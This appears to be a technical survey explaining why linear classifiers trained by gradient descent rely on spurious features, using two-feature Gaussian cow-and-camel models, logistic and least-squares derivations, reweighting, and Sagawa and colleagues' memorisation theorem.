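# Why linear classifiers trained by gradient descent use spurious features: results from two-feature Gaussian models

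## The two-feature model and how gradient descent picks a classifier

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, and a learning algorithm builds that rule from labeled examples. A spurious feature is a property of the inputs that correlates with the label during training but not afterwards. The usual training methods tend to produce classifiers that depend on spurious features, even when the same input contains a more reliable feature. Much of the theory about why this happens concerns a classifier that computes a weighted sum of just two features, one reliable and one spurious.

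*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture, and most pictures of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The paper treats a correlation as spurious if we should not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. For example, pasture might appear in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% from another, while the cows themselves look the same in both.

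### The model

The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, each with probability one half. The spurious attribute a is a hidden value that describes the background, +1 for grass and −1 for sand. It equals y with probability κ, the majority fraction, and −y otherwise. The product ay is therefore +1 with probability κ and −1 with probability 1 − κ, so its average, which is the correlation between a and y, is ρ = 2κ − 1.

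The classifier receives neither y nor a. It receives a measurement of each:

x_core, given y, follows N(y, σ_core²)

x_spu, given a, follows γ · N(a, σ_spu²)

N(m, s²) is the normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and variance s². The core feature x_core, which stands for the animal's shape, is the label plus some noise. The spurious feature x_spu stands for the background plus some noise, all multiplied by a scale γ. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analyses this model with γ = 1, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) leaves γ free. Both papers add a block of N pure-noise inputs, each with variance σ_noise²/N, so that the squared length of the block stays near σ_noise² however many inputs it has. These inputs don't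 help classify new pictures, but the classifier can use them to fit individual training points.

Only κ changes between training and testing. For instance, Holstege and colleagues train at κ = 0.9 and test at κ = 0.5, where the background does not help predict the label.

a and x_core are independent given the label y. For example, cows on grass look just as much like cows as those on sand do. Over all pictures, a and x_core correlate, but only because both depend on y. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) imposes the same condition on its tasks to rule out a complicated relation between shape and background as the cause of a failure.

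A model this bare might seem unlikely to reproduce the original problem, but it does. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, wrote the cow and camel task as a Gaussian model with five animal features and five background features, gave the background a much larger scale, and set the majority fraction to 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 in three training environments. They then shuffled the backgrounds among the test pictures. Ordinary training gave classifiers with test errors of 40% to 47%. When they shuffled the backgrounds during training as well, the error was zero to two decimals, so the animal features were sufficient all along. (They trained with Adam, a relative of plain gradient descent.)

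The running example uses κ = 0.9, σ_core² = 1 and σ_spu² = 0, with γ = 1 except where the scale matters. The background is then ±1 with no noise and matches the label 90% of the time, while the shape is noisy but correct on average. Sagawa and colleagues use the same two noise levels in one half of their main theorem, but with a much larger majority of 2,000 to 1.

### Groups and errors

The two values of y and the two values of a make four groups. In the running example, the 1,000 training pictures contain about 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. The roughly 900 pictures with a = y form the majority. The roughly 100 with a = −y form the minority, where the background is the one that usually appears with the other label.

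Average error is the share of all pictures that the classifier gets wrong, so large groups dominate it. Worst-group error is the highest error rate in any of the four groups, whatever their size. Changing κ changes only the proportions of the groups, so the average error at test time cannot exceed the worst-group error. Worst-group error is therefore sensible to report when the test-time κ is unknown.

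A linear classifier on the two features computes w_core·x_core + w_spu·x_spu and predicts the sign of the result. The reliance ratio R = γ·w_spu/w_core measures how much the classifier depends on the background. It is the spurious feature's average contribution to the output divided by the core feature's. The two contributions add up on majority pictures and oppose each other on minority pictures. With the running example's noise levels and a positive w_core, the error is Φ(−1 − R) in the majority groups and Φ(R − 1) in the minority groups, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

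| Reliance ratio R | Majority error | Minority (worst-group) error | Average error at κ = 0.9 | Average error at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core only) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 9.1% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 7.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 84.1% | 8.5% | 42.1% |
| Spurious only | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

As R rises from 0 to 1, the average error on data like the training data falls by more than half, while the worst-group error more than triples. Above R = 1, the classifier misclassifies the average minority picture. We need to explain which row gradient descent ends up on and why it is so rarely the top one.

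### A simpler variant without a minority

Some papers use a nearly identical model that has no hidden attribute a and therefore no minority group. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) draw the unstable feature from a Gaussian whose mean is the label times a value that differs between environments and may change sign. Some training points have an unstable feature of the wrong sign, but they are in the tail of a single Gaussian.

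The difference affects how much information the feature can give about the label. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' variant, the log-odds of the label grow in proportion to the feature, so an extreme enough value can make the label almost certain. In the model with an attribute, even a perfectly clear view of grass only establishes that a = +1, so the odds that the animal is a cow can't exceed κ to 1 − κ, or 9 to 1 in the running example, based on the background alone.

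The two models are identical within each group, majority or minority. Among majority points, a equals y, so the spurious feature is Gaussian around the label. Among minority points, it is Gaussian around the opposite label. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses this to show that the best linear classifiers for the two groups conflict. They have the same core weight but opposite spurious weights, and each does equally well on its own group.

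Rosenfeld and colleagues also object to the word "spurious". They point out that if the label itself produces the feature, the correlation is real but unstable. Much recent work uses "spurious" for such correlations too, and that looser sense fits here.

### Losses, gradient descent and reweighting

Training needs a measure of how badly the current weights do on each example. Let f(x) be the classifier's output, including whatever the noise coordinates contribute. The margin of an example is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct and larger when the output is further on the correct side. Three loss functions recur in this literature, and all of them depend on the margin alone:

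- logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m))
- exponential loss, e^(−m)
- squared loss, (y − f(x))², which equals (1 − m)² because y is ±1

At a margin of 3, the logistic and exponential losses are both about 0.05, and they keep falling as the margin grows. The squared loss there is 4. It is smallest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond that, so it penalises correct predictions with large margins as if they were wrong.

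Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing weights that make the average loss over the training examples small. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving the weights a little way in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest.

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that all four groups count equally in the average. In the running example, a cow on sand gets nine times the weight of a cow on grass, and in the weighted data the background no longer correlates with the label. Reweighting requires knowing the group of every training example, and it loses its effect on classifiers that can fit every training point.

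A training set is linearly separable if some weight vector gives every example a positive margin. With only two features, the running example is practically never separable once the sample is large, because some majority pictures and some minority pictures have badly misleading shape readings, and no single value of R classifies both correctly. With more noise coordinates than training points, the data are almost always separable, because fitting the labels means solving n equations in more than n unknowns, and a solution almost always exists. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) gives this argument for data with many more dimensions than points. A model with enough parameters to fit every training label exactly is called overparameterised.

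### Where gradient descent ends up

*A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) compares two cases for logistic loss. When the average loss is strongly convex, it has a single minimum, and gradient descent converges to it. When the data are separable, the loss has no minimum, because doubling any weights that classify every example correctly doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow forever. Their length doesn't affect the sign of the output, so the classifier's predictions depend only on the direction in which the weights grow.

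Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for any separable data set, any starting point and a small enough step size, the direction of the weights converges to that of the max-margin classifier. This classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a margin of at least 1. The training objective doesn't penalize long weight vectors or require margins to reach 1, so the bias toward this classifier comes from gradient descent.

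The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. Once all margins are large, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to roughly e^(−m). An example with margin 10 therefore contributes about 7 times as much as one with margin 12. When the weights have doubled in length, the margins are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. In the long run only the examples with the smallest margins contribute, and the weight vector becomes a sum of those examples, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative coefficient. A vector of that form, with margin 1 on the examples in the sum and at least 1 on the rest, is the solution of the shortest-vector problem.

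Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the result extends to a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but fails for heavier tails. Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam and similar adaptive methods have a different bias. Convergence is also extremely slow, so training can stop while the classifier is still far from its limit.

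Squared loss behaves differently because finite weights can fit the labels exactly. In an overparameterised model, infinitely many weight vectors do so, and gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest, the minimum-norm interpolator. *Fit without fear* (2021) gives the argument. Each step adds a multiple of each training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a linear combination of the training inputs. They therefore never gain a component orthogonal to all the training inputs, which would add length without changing any training output.

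Gradient descent can use a spurious feature even when there is only one training picture. For a cow on grass with x_core = 1, x_spu = 1 and no noise coordinates, the weights (1, 0) fit perfectly and ignore the background. But every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 1), so gradient descent from zero keeps the two weights equal and stops at (½, ½), where half the output comes from the grass. These weights have squared length ½, compared with 1 for the core-only solution. The max-margin classifier for this picture is also (½, ½).

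With more pictures, the outcome depends on what else is in the data. There are four explanations for why the weight on the spurious feature stays nonzero. They rest on different assumptions about the data, so more than one can be true of the same classifier.

1. The spurious feature adds information that a noisy core feature lacks, so even the most accurate classifier for the training distribution uses it.
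2. An overparameterised classifier that uses the spurious feature has fewer training points left to memorise through the noise coordinates, and so needs a shorter weight vector.
3. The imbalance between majority and minority skews the data in ways that give the spurious feature weight even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.
4. A feature with a larger scale needs a smaller weight to produce the same output, so a preference for short weight vectors favours the spurious feature whenever γ is large.

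## Explanation one: the spurious feature adds information

The simplest explanation is that using the background makes predictions more accurate, as long as new pictures have the same mix of animals and backgrounds as the training pictures. The shape reading is noisy, and the background helps when the shape is unclear. Standard training is meant to find the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the more probable label for every input and depends on both features. On this view, training works as intended, and the classifier fails because it is tested on a different mix. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the common account of shortcut learning, another name for reliance on spurious features.

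We can isolate this explanation by assuming unlimited training data and no noise coordinates. The classifier then has nothing to memorise, so any weight it puts on the background must come from the information in the background.

### The logistic solution

Let σ_spu = 0 and γ = 1, so that x_spu = a. Given a shape reading and a background, the log-odds of a cow are the sum of a shape term and a background term, because cows and camels are equally common, and shape and background are independent given the label.

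The shape term is the log of the ratio between two normal densities, one centred at +1 and one at −1:

[(x_core + 1)² − (x_core − 1)²] / (2σ_core²) = 2x_core/σ_core²

The background term is ln(κ/(1 − κ)) on grass and the negative of that on sand. Adding the two gives

log-odds of a cow = (2/σ_core²) · x_core + ln(κ/(1 − κ)) · x_spu

Logistic loss is smallest when the classifier's output equals these log-odds. Consider all pictures with the same two readings, and let p be the share of them that show cows. An output of f costs p·ln(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − p)·ln(1 + e^f) on average. The derivative with respect to f is 1/(1 + e^(−f)) − p, which is zero exactly when f = ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds happen to be linear in the two features here, so a linear classifier can reach the minimum for every picture at once. Its weights are

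w_core = 2/σ_core² and w_spu = ln(κ/(1 − κ))

The sign of the log-odds gives the more probable label, so no other rule, linear or not, has a lower average error on the training distribution.

In the running example the weights are 2 and ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so the reliance ratio R is about 1.10. A cow on sand with a shape reading of 1, the average for cows, gets an output of 2 − 2.20 = −0.20, so the classifier mislabels it as a camel. Camel is still the more probable label for a sand picture with that reading, because camels on sand make up 45% of all pictures and cows on sand only 5%. Although a reading of 1 is two standard deviations above the camel average, about 55% of the sand pictures with that reading show camels.

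A classifier that uses only the shape makes about 159 errors per 1,000 pictures, 143 of them in the majority. The logistic classifier makes about 70, with 16 in the majority and 54 in the minority. It is the better choice if future pictures have the same mix of majority and minority.

### The least-squares solution

Squared loss needs a separate calculation. Setting the derivatives of the average squared loss to zero gives two equations, whose coefficients are averages of products of the features and the label:

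(1 + σ_core²)·w_core + ρ·w_spu = 1

ρ·w_core + (1 + σ_spu²)·w_spu = ρ

Solving them gives

w_spu/w_core = ρσ_core² / (1 + σ_spu² − ρ²)

This formula allows for noise in the spurious feature, and that noise lowers the reliance. In this setting, scaling the spurious feature by γ divides w_spu by γ and leaves R unchanged, both in this formula and in the logistic solution.

In the running example ρ is 0.8, the weights are about 0.26 and 0.59, and R is 0.8/0.36 ≈ 2.22.

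| Classifier | R | Majority error | Minority error | Average error at κ = 0.9 | Average error at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Logistic | 1.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 7.0% | 27.9% |
| Least squares | 2.22 | 0.1% | 88.9% | 8.9% | 44.5% |

Both fitted classifiers do better than the core-only classifier on the training mix, but much worse than it on a balanced mix. The logistic classifier keeps its advantage as long as at least 73% of the test pictures have the usual background. The least-squares classifier needs about 82%. Using the background therefore still helps after a moderate change in the mix, but not after a large one.

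A similar gain and loss appears in a different prediction task. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem. With all the features, the model explained 85% of the variation on held-out problems. This fell to 23% when they transformed the problems in a way that changed many of the features but not how the algorithms behaved. A model restricted to the unaffected features explained 45% on both the original and the transformed problems. The full model's extra accuracy on the original problems was measured on held-out data, so it can't come from memorising individual training examples.

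### Correlation strength and core noise

For the logistic solution, R = ½·σ_core²·ln(κ/(1 − κ)). Like the least-squares ratio, it is zero when κ = 0.5, and it goes to zero as the core feature becomes exact. The two formulas nearly agree for weak correlations and separate quickly for strong ones. With σ_core² = 1 and σ_spu² = 0 they give:

| Majority fraction κ | Logistic R | Logistic minority error | Least-squares R | Least-squares minority error |
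|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 15.9% | 0 | 15.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 21.3% | 0.21 | 21.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 32.6% | 0.67 | 36.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 53.9% | 2.22 | 88.9% |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 90.3% | 24.7 | 100% |

The average minority picture falls on the wrong side above κ ≈ 0.88 for logistic loss and above κ ≈ 0.81 for squared loss.

In both formulas, R is proportional to the variance of the core noise. Cutting that variance from 1 to 0.25 at κ = 0.9 lowers the logistic R to 0.27 and the minority error to 7.3%, compared with 2.3% for the core feature alone. Measuring the core feature better therefore reduces this kind of reliance without any change to the training method.

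Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example with the same dependence on noise. A cause X₁ plus noise of variance σ² gives Y, and Y plus noise of variance 1 gives X₂. The least-squares weights for predicting Y are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. In their two training environments σ² is 10 and 20, so the weight on X₂ is 0.91 in one and 0.95 in the other. X₂ is only a consequence of Y, but it contains the noise in Y that X₁ lacks, so it predicts Y better the noisier Y is. Of the regressions that use at least one feature, only the one on X₁ alone has the same coefficients in every environment.

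### Why the two losses disagree

Squared loss and logistic loss give very different answers on the same unlimited data because a linear function can match the best unrestricted predictor only under logistic loss. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this predictor is a conditional expectation for both losses. For squared loss, it is the average label given the features, which runs from −1 to +1 and flattens out at both ends, but a linear function can't flatten out. Logistic loss first passes the linear function's output through an S-shaped curve, which in this model has exactly the right shape.

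Least squares can only give an approximation, and it depends on the data only through averages, variances and correlations. Given the label y, the background has mean 0.8y and variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the background were normally distributed with that mean and variance, a reading of +1 would give odds of about 85 to 1 for a cow. Grass actually gives odds of 9 to 1, because the background is always +1 or −1, and in the rare cases where it doesn't match the label, it takes the opposite value. Least squares gives the background the weight that would suit the normal distribution, which is about twice the correct weight relative to the shape.

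Some cows have a shape reading of 3 or 4, and a large weight on shape pushes their outputs well past 1, which squared loss penalises. The background reading never exceeds 1 in either direction, so shifting weight from the shape to the background reduces the overshoot. The best weights with the logistic ratio of 1.10 make fewer mistakes than the least-squares weights, but their average squared loss is higher, at 0.289 compared with 0.265.

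### Discriminant weights for the simpler variant

In the variant without a hidden attribute, the spurious feature is Gaussian around the label itself. Let the two features have means yμ_core and yμ_spu and variances σ_core² and σ_spu². Each feature then adds a term like the shape term above, and the weights are

w_core = 2μ_core/σ_core² and w_spu = 2μ_spu/σ_spu²

This is the linear discriminant, in which each weight is a mean divided by a variance, apart from the factor 2. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive the core weight this way and distinguish two classifiers, each optimal in some sense. The Bayes classifier uses every feature that is informative in training. Their "optimal invariant predictor" uses only features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and it minimises the worst-case loss when the other features can change arbitrarily. Least squares gives the same direction as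 the discriminant here, so the losses no longer disagree when there is no minority group.

Nagarajan and colleagues use this variant, with both means equal to the label, to show that when the core feature is noisy, the optimal classifier must also use the spurious feature. They print the weights as 1/σ, whereas the log-odds give 1/σ², but their conclusion holds either way.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) covers the case of many features. The difference between the class means is the sum of a core part and a spurious part, and the best weights for the training data are the inverse covariance matrix times that sum. Worst-group error rises as the weights align more with the spurious part and falls as they align more with the core part.

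When the two features share noise, the weaker one is partly redundant, so the best classifier gives it less relative weight than it would if the noise were independent. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data in which the core feature alone predicts the label 90% of the time and the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.6. If the spurious feature alone is right 85% of the time, the best ratio of spurious to core weight is 0.41, compared with 0.81 for independent noise.

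Some reliance on the spurious feature is therefore optimal. Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as a trained model's reliance minus this optimal amount, which they take from the linear discriminant. They trained on 3,200 examples containing only the two features, with no added noise. Linear models showed little bias, even when the spurious feature had the larger scale, while networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied on it more than the discriminant does. This is good evidence that the information the spurious feature adds explains most of its weight in a linear classifier when data are plentiful and there is nothing to memorise.

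### The minority needs the opposite sign

In the attribute model, the best spurious weights for the majority and the minority have opposite signs, because sand indicates a cow in the minority. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* derives the best weights for features with noise variance 1 and means of size μ_s (spurious) and μ_c (core). The spurious and core weights are proportional to μ_s and μ_c in the majority, and to −μ_s and μ_c in the minority.

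A linear classifier uses the same two weights for both groups. If the weights are scaled to length 1 and w_core is positive, the average margins are w_core·μ_c + w_spu·μ_s in the majority and w_core·μ_c − w_spu·μ_s in the minority. The smaller margin is w_core·μ_c − |w_spu|·μ_s, which is at most μ_c and equals μ_c only when w_spu = 0. The lowest possible worst-group error is therefore Φ(−μ_c), and any nonzero weight on the spurious feature, positive or negative, raises the worst-group error above this minimum.

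For μ_c = 1 and μ_s = 2, this error is 15.9%, whereas a separate classifier for each group would have an error of 1.3%. The paper presents this gap as a reason to train separate classifiers. The comparison overstates their advantage because it assumes that each picture goes to the classifier for its group. Someone who knew that a picture belonged to the minority could predict its label by reversing what the background suggests. Without that knowledge, even a nonlinear rule can't get the worst-group error below 15.9%. On a balanced mix of the groups, the spurious feature is independent of the label and the core feature, so the lowest possible average error is 15.9%, and the worst-group error can't be lower than the average.

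### Group-balanced weights

With unlimited data, removing the imbalance between the groups removes the spurious weight, as expected if the weight comes from the imbalance. Reweighting all four groups equally gives the same average loss as training at κ = 0.5. The logistic spurious weight becomes ln(1) = 0, and the least-squares spurious weight is zero because ρ is zero. The logistic core weight stays at 2/σ_core². Noise in the spurious feature doesn't change these results, because after reweighting the feature is independent of both the label and the shape.

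If each minority picture counts u times as much as a majority picture, the logistic spurious weight in the running example is ln(9/u). At u = 3 the weight is half its original value, and the minority error falls from 53.9% to 32.6%. At u = 9, which fully balances the groups, the weight is zero and the minority error is 15.9%, but the average error on the original mix rises from 7.0% to 15.9%. Above u = 9 the weight is negative, so a sand background counts as evidence for a cow. Tsipras and colleagues have a theorem on this kind of trade-off between minority and average error, and Nagarajan and colleagues count them among those who explain the failure by a noisy core feature.

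### Where the explanation stops

Everything so far depends on a noisy core feature, and theorists often add that noise deliberately. In their simulations, Sagawa and colleagues use 100 core coordinates with noise variance 100 each and 100 spurious coordinates with noise variance 1 each, at κ = 0.9, to encourage the model to use the spurious ones. Averaging each set gives a core feature with noise variance 1 and a spurious feature with noise variance 0.01, almost exactly as in the running example. *NeuronTune* (2025), which analyses a regression model, likewise sets the core noise far above the spurious noise so that the model learns the spurious attribute. Such models show what happens when the spurious feature adds information, but not that the failure requires it.

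Many real tasks don't obviously have this noise. Puli and colleagues give two standard image datasets as examples: CelebA, where the task is to recognise celebrities' hair colour, and Waterbirds, where it is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The hair or the bird in the picture determines the label, so the background adds no information. Sagawa and colleagues still found that ordinary training gives a high worst-group error on both datasets, whatever the model's size.

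A defender of the information explanation could reasonably reply that the classifier doesn't see the bird itself. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, the trained part of the model received the output of a fixed, pretrained network, and that output may well be a noisy measurement of the bird. This makes the explanation hard to reject with image data alone.

This explanation doesn't work for synthetic data in which the core feature is the label, so the spurious feature adds no information. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 such examples with κ = 0.9, a spurious feature multiplied by 10, and 298 noise coordinates. The classifier fitted every training example, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data with κ = 0.1, where the core feature alone would have given 100%.

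Holstege and colleagues set both noise variances to 0.01 and κ to 0.9, for which the formula gives a least-squares R of about 0.02. Ordinary logistic regression, with a scale of 5 and many noise coordinates, relied on the spurious feature enough to fail on the minority. They then whitened the inputs, transforming them to be uncorrelated and each have variance 1. They prove that when the noise coordinates outnumber the training points, the max-margin classifier on whitened data approaches weights that, on the two real features, are exactly the unlimited-data least-squares weights for equal noise levels. The information in the spurious feature therefore accounts for an R of about 0.02 in this example, and most of the reliance under ordinary training must have another source.

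Tanaka and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that, in training, carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but carries none in deployment. Under that definition, Puli and colleagues' example has no spurious feature, although its classifier fails in the usual way.

As σ_core goes to zero, the logistic spurious weight stays at ln(κ/(1 − κ)) while the core weight grows without limit, so R goes to zero. At σ_core = 0 the data are separable, and with γ = 1 any weights with w_core > |w_spu| classify every picture correctly. Scaling up any such weights drives the loss towards zero, so the loss no longer determines how much the classifier uses the background. The information explanation then gives no reason for the classifier to use the background at all.

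## Explanation two: using the spurious feature requires less memorisation

Reweighting removes the spurious weight when the classifier has only two features and plenty of data, but it often fails on models large enough to fit every training label. Sagawa and colleagues' explanation for this failure is also a second explanation for the spurious weight. A model that fits every training label must memorise the pictures that its features get wrong. The background misleads only on minority pictures, while a noisy view of the animal misleads on some share of all pictures. A classifier that uses the background can therefore have less to memorise.

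### Larger models do worse on the minority

Sagawa and colleagues trained models of many sizes with the reweighted loss. On CelebA, where blond hair is much more common among women than among men, they trained a small image network at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%.

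On Waterbirds they fitted logistic regressions to between 1 and 10,000 random nonlinear features computed from the pretrained network's output. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 features. Among the models that fitted every training label, the lowest was 42.4%. On both datasets the average test error fell as the models got larger, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen the largest models.

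The errors were highest in the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land. In the usual training sets, according to Holstege and colleagues, 1,387 of 162,770 photographs show blond men and 56 of 4,795 show waterbirds on land. A large model labels all 56 of those training pictures correctly but mislabels many new ones. Sagawa and colleagues informally call this memorising.

A model could fit every label without using the background. The small models learned patterns that work fairly well in every group, although they misclassified 12.4% of the worst training group on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. A larger model could use the same patterns and memorise the remaining pictures, which would give it zero training error and a low worst-group error. Training evidently leads to a different perfect fit, and we need to explain why.

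Ordinary training fails on the worst group at every model size. Its worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, while its average error was as low as 4.6% and 4.2%, respectively. Increasing model size therefore hurts worst-group performance in these experiments by undoing the benefit of reweighting.

### The simulation

Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiment on synthetic data to find out which properties of the data matter. They used the core and spurious coordinates described in the last section, with 2,700 majority and 300 minority training points. The model was again a reweighted logistic regression on random nonlinear features.

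The best worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit every label. Averaging the core coordinates and ignoring the rest would give 15.9%, so even this model was far from optimal. For the largest models, the worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, although they did very well on the majority. Ordinary training without weights gave a worst-group error above 48% at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues then replaced the spurious coordinates with noise centred on zero, which removed their information about the background. Larger models no longer did worse, and a model that fitted every label had the lowest worst-group error. The harm from larger models therefore depends on the spurious feature and isn't a general effect of fitting noisy data.

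They also varied two properties of the data:

- **The majority fraction κ.** A higher κ raised the worst-group error of small and large models alike, but it hurt the large ones more. At κ = 0.5 the large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one.
- **The ratio σ_core²/σ_spu².** They changed this ratio through the spurious noise alone, so the lowest achievable worst-group error stayed the same. A higher ratio hardly affected the small models but made the large ones worse. Small models did better than large ones only when the ratio was at least 1.

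Both results fit the memorisation explanation. A classifier that uses only the background has to memorise the minority group, which shrinks as κ rises. If the background feature is noisy, the classifier must also memorise part of the majority group, and the advantage of using the background disappears.

### Memorising through noise coordinates

Random nonlinear features are hard to analyse, so Sagawa and colleagues turned to the linear model with x_core, x_spu and N noise coordinates. Here "memorising" has an exact meaning. Gradient descent from zero and the max-margin problem both give noise weights that are a combination of the training points' noise vectors:

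w_noise = Σ α_i · x_noise,i

Each noise vector has a squared length near σ_noise², but the inner product of two different noise vectors is typically around σ_noise²/√N, which is much smaller when N is large. The term α_i · x_noise,i therefore changes the output on training point i by about α_i·σ_noise² and hardly changes the output on any other point, including new ones. A classifier memorises point i if the absolute value of α_i is at least a fixed constant divided by σ_noise².

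Memorising a point also adds about α_i²·σ_noise² to the squared length of the weight vector. The max-margin classifier keeps the whole vector as short as possible, so it balances the length added by memorisation against the length added by the weights on the two real features.

Sagawa and colleagues checked that the linear model behaves like the simulation. With σ_core² = 1, σ_spu² = 0.01 and σ_noise² = 1, its worst-group error closely matched that of the random-feature model once both could fit every label. The two differ at small sizes because a model with very few random features can't express a good rule, whereas a linear classifier with no noise coordinates can still use x_core.

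### The theorem

Let n_maj and n_min be the numbers of majority and minority training points. The first half of the theorem in Sagawa and colleagues assumes that

- κ ≥ 2000/2001
- σ_core² ≥ 1
- σ_spu² ≤ 1/(16·ln(100·n_maj))
- σ_noise² ≤ n_maj/600²
- n_min ≥ 100

Under these conditions, for all sufficiently large N, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability over the draw of the training data.

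The second half covers the case N = 0, with κ = 2000/2001, σ_core² = 1 and σ_spu² = 0. As n_maj and n_min grow without limit, the classifier that minimises the reweighted logistic loss has a worst-group error below 1/4.

These conditions are extreme. A minority of 100 examples requires a majority of at least 200,000. At that size, the standard deviation of the spurious noise can be at most about 0.06, which keeps every background reading in the training set within 0.2 of its true value. In Waterbirds, the majority outnumbers the minority by only about 19 to 1.

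N₀ can't be used to estimate the size of real models either. The proof assumes N is large enough that no two noise vectors have an inner product above σ_noise²/n⁶, which requires on the order of n¹² noise coordinates.

For N = 0, the weights learned with reweighting converge to (2/σ_core², 0), the core-only solution from the last section, which has an error of 15.9% in every group. (The printed proof divides by the variance of the output instead of the standard deviation, but the correct calculation confirms the bound.) Convergence takes a lot of data because the bound on the variance of the weights is proportional to 1/(κ(1 − κ)n). At a ratio of 2,000 to 1, this bound is about 180 times as large as at κ = 0.9 for the same n.

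The theorem shows that noise coordinates can make reweighting fail where it would otherwise succeed. Its two halves don't compare large and small models under ordinary training. Without reweighting, the logistic formula for N = 0 gives a reliance ratio of ½·ln(2000) ≈ 3.8, and the minority error is above 99%.

### The length of the two solutions

The main idea of the proof is in two propositions, which compare weight vectors that fit the training data without using one of the two real features.

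The first proposition covers classifiers with w_core = 0. At least one of them has a squared length of at most

c₁ + c₂·n_min/σ_noise²

for some constants c₁ and c₂. Sagawa and colleagues construct it directly. They set w_spu to 1.3125, which gives every majority point a margin above 1 with nothing memorised. The same weight gives each minority point a margin as low as −1.6, so they memorise every minority point with a coefficient of size 2.61/σ_noise². The squared length is then about 1.7 + 6.8·n_min/σ_noise².

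The second proposition covers classifiers with w_spu = 0. Every one of them has a squared length of at least

c₃·n/σ_noise²

because the shape reading is on the wrong side for a fixed share of all points, about 16% when σ_core² = 1. A positive core weight can't give these points a positive margin, so the classifier has to memorise them. Their number grows with the whole training set.

If the minority is a small enough share of the data, the classifier that uses the spurious feature therefore has the shorter weight vector. The constants in the proof require a share of about 2% or less, so the propositions don't establish this for the running example, where the share is 10%.

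The max-margin classifier may use both features, so the full proof has to cover every weight vector that fits the data. The proof starts from the fact that the max-margin vector can't be longer than the vector constructed above. This limits how much memorisation the max-margin vector can contain, and at most 0.5% of the majority points can have a coefficient above 0.9/σ_noise².

The next step relates this share to the worst-group error. Let s be the standard deviation of the classifier's output within a group. Apart from small constants, the classifier memorises at least a share Φ((0.1 − w_core − w_spu)/s) of the majority, and its minority error is at least Φ((w_spu − w_core)/s). A larger spurious weight lowers the first bound and raises the second. The two arguments of Φ add up to at least −2w_core/s, which is never below −2 when σ_core² ≥ 1. If the memorised share is 0.6%, which allows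 for the small constants, the first argument is at most −2.51. The second must then be at least 0.51, so the minority error is above 2/3.

### Why reweighting has no effect

Group weights don't appear in the max-margin problem, so they can't change its solution. Sagawa and colleagues show that the reweighted and ordinary logistic losses lead to the same classifier on separable data, both as a penalty on the classifier's weights shrinks to zero and in the limit of gradient descent.

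A short calculation shows how the weights lose their influence during training. For a minority picture in the running example, which has a relative weight of nine, the weighted logistic loss at a large margin m is about

9·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln 9))

Multiplying the loss by nine is thus equivalent to subtracting ln 9 ≈ 2.2 from the margin. This shift matters a great deal while the margins are around 2, but becomes negligible as they grow without limit. Much larger weights increase the shift only slightly. The largest CelebA group has 52 times as many photographs as the smallest, and a weight of 52 shifts the margin by ln 52 ≈ 3.95.

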